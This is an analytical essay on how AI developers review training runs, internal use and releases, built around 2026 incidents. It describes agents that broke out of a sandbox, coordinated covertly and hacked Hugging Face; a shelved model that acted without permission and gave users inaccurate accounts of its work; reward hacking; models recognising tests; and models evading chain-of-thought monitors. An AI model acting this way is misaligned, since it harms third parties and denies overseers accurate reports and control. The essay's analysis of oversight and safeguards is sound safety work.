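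The brief, by four former technology officials at American government agencies, connects the failure to cuts in OpenAI's safety staff and testing time. Those cuts may have contributed, but the evidence is circumstantial. According to OpenAI, the reviewers completed their usual steps, and more time for the same tests would not have produced a sycophancy test, though it might have let the uneasy testers work out what was bothering them. Georgetown Law also asked who had approved the update and what results it had needed, which OpenAI's account leaves out. The Safety Advisory Group probably never considered the update, since that group deals with severe risks and the update changed the model's personality.

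### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception and unreliability as a reason to block a launch, even when it could not measure the problem exactly. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give testers' impressions more weight and explain the known limitations of even small updates. In some cases, volunteers would try a model before launch.

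In July 2025 Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged an independent check of them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published the next month, included results on sycophancy. The sections on health, hallucinations and alignment in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) include simulated conversations about mental health and tests for deceiving users, but none of their headings mentions sycophancy. OpenAI may test for it under another name, or may no longer consider it important enough for a heading. Given the lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health, OpenAI should clarify which explanation is correct.

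OpenAI has done better at publishing information about small updates. In May 2025 it opened a web page for safety results that it could update after launch, because system cards mostly describe a model on the day of release (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*). *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026) is a separate safety document for an October update, with its own tests of behaviour, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists another for Luna later that month. Outsiders can hardly check whether OpenAI keeps its promise to listen to testers, because it does not publish what they say. GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest sign that a model's behaviour can now block its launch.

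### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave users an inaccurate account of what it had done. It had also improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or giving up before a task is complete. Training a model to push through obstacles probably also makes it more likely to push through restrictions, which is why Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a "trade-off" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

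The Associated Press (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers had voiced the concerns, without naming the researchers. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI has not published the test scores or the level required for release, or said whether anyone argued for releasing the model.

The level matters because the version already on sale had similar problems. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it described a new test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, of whether a model facing a very hard task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rate of 0% for Astra and 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. In simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, however, Astra completed an unauthorised attack through other companies' software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern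 Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some runs, Astra reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway.

Both results could be right. The institute ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. OpenAI's training may also have taught Astra to behave well in situations close to the Hugging Face break-in, but not as well in others. A decision-maker who saw only the 0% result would have been far too confident. OpenAI's September system card has a section on the institute's alignment tests, so the company knew at least some of the findings when it released the model.

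Outside experts mostly welcomed the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of Oxford wanted independent oversight of such decisions and warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault may not remove the fault.

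OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of GPT-6.1 Astra's deceptive behaviour, use training that rewards the correct behaviour, and keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI said in the system card, quoted by thezvi, that the new version did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting" its work. This seems close to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. The new version also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

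GPT-6.2 may still be a large improvement on GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that OpenAI shelved. Outsiders can't tell, because developers publish system cards for the models they release. OpenAI published one in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, a different model, but there is no public card for Astra. A company that refuses a release should publish a short record of the failed tests and their results, so that readers can compare them with the next version's results. OpenAI seems to have learned something from the episode. Its October and November safety documents list a test called ["Blocker Deception"], which is not among the deception tests in the original September card's table of contents.

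OpenAI made a better decision in 2026 than in 2025, since it held back a more persistent model that many customers would probably have liked. But the decision was also easier, because OpenAI had already paused training of its most advanced models, its agents had been caught on government websites, and its president was due at the White House the next day. A company under less scrutiny might have been more willing to accept the same test results.

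### When a rival is less careful

A decision-maker also has to consider what competitors are doing. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. There is no public sign that OpenAI has used this clause, and its rewrite of the framework may change the clause.

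OpenAI reasons that a safeguard does little good if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose a rival's unprotected model already helps ten groups plan cyberattacks. If OpenAI relaxes its filters, some of those groups might switch to its model, but the number of attacks might hardly change. This argument holds only if the two models are about equally useful to criminals. It fails for a model that misbehaves by itself, because the harm it does adds to the harm done by the rival's model. If each company's agents break into one hospital a year, there are two break-ins instead of one. OpenAI's clause would be safer if it applied only to misuse.

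The promise to stay more protective than the rival is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but each company could sincerely believe its own safeguards are better. Rivals may also publish too little for their safeguards to be compared. When the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' frameworks from 2025, it found no public safety framework at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

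In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic pledged to pause if a model reached a capability threshold before the matching safeguards were in place. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, no longer committed the company to pausing regardless of what others did. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic gave three reasons for changing its policy. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, as with the biological tests, so crossing one did little to persuade other companies or governments to act. Political priorities had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. And one company might be unable to put in place some of the safeguards for more powerful models. The research organisation RAND, for example, had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined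 its future safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but this would have defeated the purpose of the policy. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also publishes non-binding safety goals and grades its own progress.

Critics in the AI safety community replied that a commitment isn't real if a company can drop it just before it becomes expensive. Some said that Anthropic's employees had told them the policy was binding, and that people had taken jobs on that understanding. They also pointed out that Anthropic's leaders stood to make a lot of money from continuing, and argued that the company should have campaigned openly for a legal pause rather than assuming the politics couldn't change. Defenders of the change answered that nobody should have expected the first version of a new kind of policy to last, and that early proposals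 for such policies had included exceptions for when competitors were reckless. A strict rule can also distort the evidence, because staff who know that crossing a threshold means a pause have a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it.

The ambiguity of the tests was a good reason to rewrite the thresholds, but it does not explain why a pause should depend on a competitor's position. The argument for that condition is that stopping alone would let someone less careful take the lead. This may be correct, but every developer can make the same argument about the others, and Anthropic judges the size of its own lead.

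The delays of autumn 2026 show that OpenAI and Anthropic will give up some time for safety. OpenAI lost about seven weeks between shelving one Astra and releasing the next, and in November Anthropic delayed early training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called such delays "costly", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But investors did not seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

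Neither delay tested what a company would do if waiting meant falling behind. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei thinks the leading American developers are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are six to 12 months behind. On those figures, a leading company that delayed by six weeks would lose part of its lead but probably keep its place. Both companies had also called publicly for a slower pace, so each could expect the other to be under pressure to wait. Amodei still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, as quoted by KTVU. He wants regulators to be able to block any developer's release, which would make it harder for a company to justify a risky launch by pointing to a rival.

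## Reviewing training and internal use before release

A review held just before release cannot prevent harm that a model causes during training or testing. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so such a review would not have covered it.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to earn rewards in ways that nobody intended. If engineers discover this only after training, they have to undo behavior that has been rewarded many times. By then, the company's staff may have used the model to help build its successor.

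### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. It tested two models as agents. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers with safeguards on, and the other was the prototype, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. It relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated set of computers with no direct internet access, where agents could install software only from a package store that OpenAI ran.

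Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of them, but the agents rarely gave up. They were supposed to work alone, yet they left one another notes in the package store, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. They then used passwords left exposed online and previously unknown software flaws to get out of the sandbox and into Hugging Face's systems.

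In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were trying to get the test's solutions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports instead that most of the agents had already found an answer by cheating. After reading about the test online, they believed the grading software would also check how they had got the answer, so they kept looking for a way to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the software made no such check, and the break-in did not raise their scores. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

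Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. In less than 13 hours, they went from access to a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour. METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

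Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, stopped it, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI's security software raised an alert on 19 July, but about odd activity on OpenAI's own network. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was behind the intrusion when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed passwords and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

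OpenAI calls the evaluation "routine testing" and does not mention any review that approved it beforehand. According to the technical report, the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the investigation and the repairs. If there was no prior review, that may have been a gap in the rules rather than a breach of them. Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the group's review starts from a report of test results, so someone has to run the dangerous tests before the review can begin.

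### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package store to communicate and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

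On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic crashed the package store. After finding the next day that the agents had gained administrator control of it, responders took it offline, rebuilt it and removed the passwords the agents had used. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet.

The on-call staff had a reasonable excuse in June, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, and these seemed to be doing it inside a sandbox. The excuse was weaker by 5 July, but the leaders handling that incident did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, although another team had seen it in May. They treated the problem as a broken server and fixed it. Someone who studied model behaviour might have asked why agents that were supposed to work alone were cooperating.

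OpenAI also had chain-of-thought monitoring, software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour. It ran this software on many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the filters, which would have lowered the test scores, but that reason does not apply to a monitor that only flags misbehaviour. Monitoring might well have worked, because the agents often wrote down what they were doing. One noted that it was attacking a third party, "potentially outside intended scope", and carried on.

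OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitor to better spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the early July version might have done worse. Outsiders have not examined the earlier warnings as closely as the attack. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

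### Break-ins during other developers' tests

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations. It found the intrusions by reviewing old test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. KTVU reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 runs, while the blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that models had unintended access to the open internet in 141,006 runs. If Zvi is right, the sandbox was open in all of those runs, a much larger failure than three break-ins suggest.

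Meta and Google had similar incidents. In August, Meta blamed a break-in by its Muse model on a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular, a security start-up. In September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked into three companies in May.

A misconfigured sandbox is much easier to catch than an unknown software flaw. Before each evaluation, an engineer can take a few minutes to try opening a public website from inside the sandbox. This check would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, because they bypassed a correctly configured sandbox.

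Zvi also questions Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company relied partly on its ability to notice misbehaviour by checking its logs. Anthropic had not noticed the open internet connection until it searched its old records. The objection is fair, although outsiders can make it only because Anthropic published so much.

The same report covers a model that Anthropic describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and plans to use only internally. A developer's most capable model may therefore never go through release review.

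### Monitoring and pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI first had to find everything running on the prototype and closely related models. On 20 July it linked its agents to the break-in, and on 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version. To stop a dangerous model quickly, a company therefore needs an up-to-date list of where every copy is running.

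In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and during that time it moved staff to security and alignment. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that many projects involving Astra or cybersecurity would also stay paused until they met a tougher standard.

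OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. For models in Astra's class, it requires this monitoring for all tool use. A second kind of monitor examines the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). Constantin estimates that this second monitor increases the computing needed by about 20%.

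The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. OpenAI aims to send a notification within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Responders then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't. If everything works, the pause comes about an hour after detection, which would probably have been fast enough in July, when the agents took several hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI is also building a way to stop an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

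The new sandboxes have two separate network barriers, so a single unknown flaw should not let an agent out. High-risk work has no direct or indirect internet connection, apart from a controlled service that supplies stored copies of web pages for specific tasks. OpenAI is also developing tools that use its own models to regularly attack the sandboxes.

These measures did not prevent the September lapse with the faulty network setting, after which OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. That month it also called for structured safety documentation for frontier reinforcement learning runs.

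OpenAI's written rules also need to change. The April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only once a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, so they cannot protect the test that establishes whether a model has reached it. In August, OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework, in which outside organisations will take part. It also said it needed a broader approach than the framework provided and now required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training".

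The safety reviews between stages that OpenAI described in November may not fully close the gap. Only a few researchers used the prototype that broke into Hugging Face, so it might have counted as still in the research stage. In that case, only checks within the research stage could have caught the problem.

### Anthropic's three delays

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will be at least six weeks and that no particular incident prompted it. Press reports of Anthropic's announcement on 30 November disagreed about whether the six-week delay was to training or release. In his essay, Dario Amodei described three separate delays, of which the six-week one was to training.

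Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could make its misuse filters good enough for more capable models. It had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model as well. Johnson, who quotes both passages but applies the six weeks to the release, says Anthropic limited the model's use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. In effect, Anthropic staged the model's release to its own employees.

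Anthropic is using the extra time before pretraining to move well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The company has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computers to protect its most sensitive model weights. Smaller research projects will continue during the delay.

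Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone will decide when it is ready. Anthropic had also already told investors about the delay of "more than a month" in a filing on 26 October. Tech Trenches still accepts that Anthropic probably postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

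Anthropic is also experimenting with a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable. If a new model has a hidden fault and immediately starts writing training code or data for its successor, the successor may inherit the fault before anyone has found it. Safety and security work is exempt, but this work is hard to separate from work that improves capabilities. For example, a model that finds errors in training code can make the next model both safer and more capable.

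Two weeks may not be long enough. At OpenAI, 69 days passed between the first note on the message board, on 12 May, and the discovery that the agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. That is closer to the 69 days at OpenAI, but a longer wait helps only if someone uses the time to examine the model.

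### A review for a training run

Suppose a developer plans a three-month reinforcement learning run to improve a coding agent. In its safety case, the developer might claim that the run will not seriously harm anyone outside the company. It could support this claim by showing that the model can't cause such harm, that it can't get out of the sandbox, that it would not try, or that staff would stop it in time.

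OpenAI depended almost entirely on the sandbox in July. The model could do harm, its training had rewarded it for getting round restrictions, and the monitor was off. A better rule would require at least two safety arguments that do not rely on the same evidence. The developer should update the safety case during the run, because training can make an argument about the model's abilities out of date within weeks.

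Before the run starts, the team should show that:

- a red team, helped by the company's best available model, has failed to get out of the sandbox, and the second barrier holds when the team deliberately opens the first;
- every task has a solution, or the model can earn a reward for correctly reporting that it does not;
- the monitor catches most of the examples of misbehaviour that testers have planted in the logs;
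- staff have practised shutting down every copy of the model and know how long it takes.

The second condition deals with a fault that OpenAI found in its own training. Some tasks had broken tools or missing files, and agents earned rewards for finding a way round the problem. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the prototype and found that this kind of probing had become more common as the run went on. Engineers cannot check every task in a large run by hand, so some impossible tasks will get through, and the model also needs a safe way to give up on them.

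The team should agree on the conditions for stopping a training run before it starts. Agreeing is much harder late at night during the run, when stopping may mean that a colleague loses several weeks of work.

| What staff see | What they do at once | Who can approve a restart |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reaches an address that is not on the approved list | Stop the run and cut its network connection | Heads of security and safety together |
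| Agents communicate when they should be working alone | Stop the affected tasks and save the logs | Heads of security and safety together |
| A checkpoint is much more capable than forecast | Pause and test the sandbox again | The review group |
| Cheating rises at three checkpoints in a row | Pause and remove the tasks that reward it | An alignment researcher from outside the team |
| The monitor stops working | Pause until it is back | The engineer on call |

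OpenAI would have stopped in late May under either of the first two rows. It might also have stopped under the fourth, since cheating rose during the runs that produced the prototype.

A security engineer and someone who understands how the model was trained should both be on call every night. Either should be able to stop the run without asking anyone. Restarting should be harder, and the manager whose deadline depends on the run should have no say in it. Whoever takes the call should also see all earlier alerts about the same model, which would have helped on 5 July.

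The finished model needs another review before anyone at the company uses it. The company might start with 50 employees and block the model's access to the code for training future models, then add users after two weeks if the logs look normal. It should decide separately whether the model may help build its successor, because a fault could then spread to a model that nobody has tested.

### Whether the lost time is worth it

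If each false alarm pauses a run for six hours, 56 of them would delay a developer as much as OpenAI's two-week pause did. Developers can therefore tolerate a fairly sensitive alarm, provided that staff keep taking it seriously. After 50 false alarms, the person on call may be inclined to dismiss the next one.

If constant monitoring adds 20% to the computing for a full year of training, the company loses the equivalent of about 61 days, or more than four two-week pauses. Monitoring could still be worthwhile even if it saved the developer less time than that, because it could also prevent harm to others. For example, Hugging Face had to investigate the attack and repair its systems, though it had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

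In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that spending more on preventing risks is no longer enough, and that developers must improve their models more slowly so that prevention can keep up. His critics doubt that short delays will achieve this. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi writes that Amodei has to assume that good operations and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, and he is not confident that they can. Even if Zvi is right about more powerful models, better operations would probably have prevented most of the break-ins of 2026. Several began with a wrong setting, and OpenAI's followed weeks of warnings.

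Stopping is usually least disruptive early, when the evidence for stopping is weakest. If OpenAI had stopped the ExploitGym run on 27 June and kept it off until someone understood the message board, it might have lost a few weeks of one test's results. It ended up shutting down a whole family of models and pausing training unrelated to the test.

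## Limiting harm after release

A faulty model withdrawn after three days will usually harm far more people than the same model withdrawn within an hour. How quickly a company can withdraw it depends largely on work done before launch, because staff who have just discovered a fault have little time to work out who may switch the model off, which older version can replace it, and whether that version still runs.

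### Choosing corrections and alarm levels

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts the methods security teams use after computer break-ins. It sorts the measures a developer can take into five groups, from limits on particular users to complete shutdown. The developer of the hypothetical email agent could use all five.

| Kind of correction | Example for the email agent | Main drawback |
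|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block accounts that attack the agent, or serve only approved customers | Attackers can open new accounts |
| Limits on frequency | Cut the maximum from 20 messages an hour to two | Leaks continue, only more slowly |
| Limits on features | Switch off forwarding | Honest users lose it too |
| Limits on uses | Forbid use by hospitals and law firms | The company must know who its customers are |
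| Shutdown | Withdraw the agent from everyone | Customers' own software may stop working |

A model may need correcting even if nobody has changed it. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a company raises the number of prompts that users may send each hour. Agents that users had built on the model used to stall after a few minutes, but the higher limit makes them practical, and a political group uses them to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except a list of safety-critical customers, such as emergency services.

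Each correction needs a threshold, the number or kind of cases that triggers it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild corrections and a high one for shutdown, so that a false alarm rarely takes the whole model offline. A developer might block an account after three attacks on the email agent, but switch off forwarding for everyone as soon as one private document leaks. Developers should normally count cases over a fixed period, because any popular product will eventually reach a threshold of 40 complaints since launch, however safe it is.

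Some corrections have to be automatic because people may not have time to decide what to do. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in less than an hour. But automatic rules cover only the problems people expected, so people also need the authority to act. At Toyota, any worker on the production line could pull a cord to stop it. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' cases, a model starts hijacking other customers' requests at night. An automatic rule cuts off most customers when more than 3% of answers are unsatisfactory, and the head of the security team then shuts the model down completely while the chief executive is asleep.

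As with training runs, more people should be able to stop a model than to start it. Someone might then withdraw it unnecessarily, and if a hospital depends on the model, patients could die. O'Brien and colleagues want such customers to agree a fallback in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. They also suggest writing exceptions into contracts that guarantee a minimum level of service. Otherwise, a company could come under pressure to bring back a dangerous model because every hour offline costs it money.

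Engineers should rehearse the rollback before launch by moving some traffic to the new version and back, and timing the switch. They may find that they no longer have enough servers for the old version, or that customers have built programs around a feature it lacks. The old version may have the same fault, so someone should test it before switching everyone back. A rollback also cannot recall emails that an agent has already sent.

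### What developers had added by 2026

In 2023 corrections mostly applied to whole models, features or groups of users, but developers can now correct a single task. An OpenAI monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions while customers use it, and stops activity that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be asked to review the action before the task continues, while a task running through another company's software stops. Anthropic has a similar arrangement for misuse, in which the older Opus 4.8 answers when a filter blocks a request to Fable 5.

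Monitors can also miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors in tests, the model sometimes succeeded. There is less evidence that it would evade them without being told to, but a developer should not treat a lack of alerts as proof that nothing is wrong.

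The other addition is a scale for judging jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people can find it.

Anthropic is drafting the jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It promises to start work on temporary fixes as soon as it confirms the most severe kind of jailbreak, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. OpenAI also has a 24-hour response programme. Neither company explains in these announcements who may withdraw a model or how long a full rollback would take. The response plan should specify both and include the legal reporting deadlines.

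### A fault in one conversation in 100,000

Suppose a new chatbot has a fault that harms one user in every 100,000 conversations, and people have 100 million conversations with it a day. If the company releases it to everyone, the fault causes 1,000 cases of harm a day. An alarm set at 40 cases goes off in just under an hour. Staff then take three days to find the cause and restore the old version, during which the fault causes 3,000 more cases, for a total of about 3,040.

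If the company instead sends only 1% of traffic to the new version, the fault causes ten cases a day. The alarm goes off after four days, and the three-day response adds 30 cases, for a total of about 70.

Both releases have 40 cases before the alarm, so the whole saving of 2,970 comes from the response time. In general:

total cases = A + r × f × T

Here A is the number of cases that triggers the alarm, r is the number of cases a day at full release, f is the share of traffic that gets the new version, and T is the response time in days. A staged release reduces f, and a well-rehearsed rollback reduces T.

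| Situation | Full release | 1% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Three-day response | 3,040 | 70 |
| One-hour response | about 82 | about 40 |
| Three-day response, but only one case in ten reaches the alarm | 3,400 | 430 |

If a company responds within an hour, staging prevents only about 42 cases. But few companies should count on being that fast. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o in 2025, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company didn't learn of the Hugging Face break-in until a week after it occurred.

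The last row shows why complaints alone make a poor alarm. If only one harmed user in ten complains, the company has to wait for 400 cases, which takes 40 days at 1% of traffic. A company that planned to widen the release after two weeks would do so before the alarm went off. Even if every case were counted, the first stage would have to last a little over five days at 1% to give a 95% chance of reaching 40 cases, because cases arrive at random.

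A fault 100 times rarer would almost certainly get through the first stage, because at 1% of traffic it would take more than a year to cause the 40 cases that set off the alarm. After full release it would cause ten cases a day, so the alarm would go off in about four days and the total would reach about 70. That many cases may be tolerable for embarrassing answers but not for deaths.

### Harms that staging does not reduce

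An alarm that triggers only after 40 cases is useless against a single catastrophic event. Suppose that one conversation in 10 billion leads to a disaster. A month at 1% of traffic produces 30 million conversations, so the disaster has only a 0.3% chance of happening during the first stage. If the month passes without one, the company releases the model to everyone, and the disaster then takes about 100 days on average to occur. Staging has delayed the disaster by a month without making it less likely, unless staff used that month to find the danger in some other way.

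Slow harms can go undetected because no single conversation counts as an incident. A user might become a little more dependent on a chatbot every week for a year. O'Brien and colleagues recognise that such harms may never register as incidents, and they are unsure whether the corrections they propose would work against these harms. A company could look for slow harms by keeping some users on the old version and comparing them with similar users on the new one after several months, but it can't do this if it moves everyone to the new version after a week.

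A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights. In the example, the fault would keep causing 1,000 cases a day, or 365,000 a year, for as long as people used the faulty copies. Limiting the first download to a few people would not help much, since any of them could pass the files on. O'Brien and colleagues therefore exclude openly published models from their framework. A developer has the same problem if someone steals the weights. Before publishing weights, a developer can at least run the model on its own servers for a few months, while it can still withdraw the model.

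### Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

When a single misuse could do great damage, who has a model and what they can do with it matter more than how many people have it. Anthropic and OpenAI both applied this in 2026, Anthropic mainly by restricting who could use a model and OpenAI by restricting which functions were available.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company was worried enough to spend 24 hours reviewing an early version's behaviour before staff could use it widely, which it had never done before. On 7 April Anthropic gave the model to an initial group of about 50 selected organisations that maintain important software, under terms that allowed only cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that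 by June these partners had found, but not necessarily repaired, more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company invited about 150 more organisations that month.

Anthropic said in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this restriction. Its written rules would apparently have allowed a general release, so the decision depended on the judgement of the people in charge at the time.

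Limiting access to a few users also makes each account more valuable to a thief. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that considers keeping a model available to approved customers during an attack but decides against it because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI was holding back GPT-6 Astra for more testing. About four weeks later, on 3 September, OpenAI released the model much more widely. Only testers got the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions at first, and OpenAI planned to open them to more defenders later through the Daybreak Blue programme. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, the general version refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Accounts that seem risky get a stricter version.

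The split depends on those safeguards, because everyone's version is built on the same model. A user who gets past them may reach some of the abilities that OpenAI meant only for testers, a risk that withholding the model would have avoided. But the release let millions of people with no interest in hacking use Astra for other work. The safeguards had a small drawback for them, as OpenAI warned that its checks might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

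### Who suspended Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic combined the two approaches by releasing one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small number of trusted partners. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on both.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off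 for everyone.

The government ordered a restriction on some users, and Anthropic shut off access for everyone because it had not built a tool to block only those users. This particular order would have been hard to foresee, but O'Brien and colleagues had already included blocking a group of users in their 2023 list and warned that companies might need to verify who their customers are. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers to consider whether they need controls based on nationality. A drawback of such controls is that users would have to give identity documents to a chatbot company.

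Anthropic thought the order was unjustified. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. On the scale it later proposed, the jailbreak would score low on how far it went beyond existing tools. The government can reasonably reply that on 12 June nobody had finished those tests, and it could not know whether the same jailbreak would unlock something worse. An agreed scale might have helped both sides decide which tests to run first, though it would not have removed that uncertainty.

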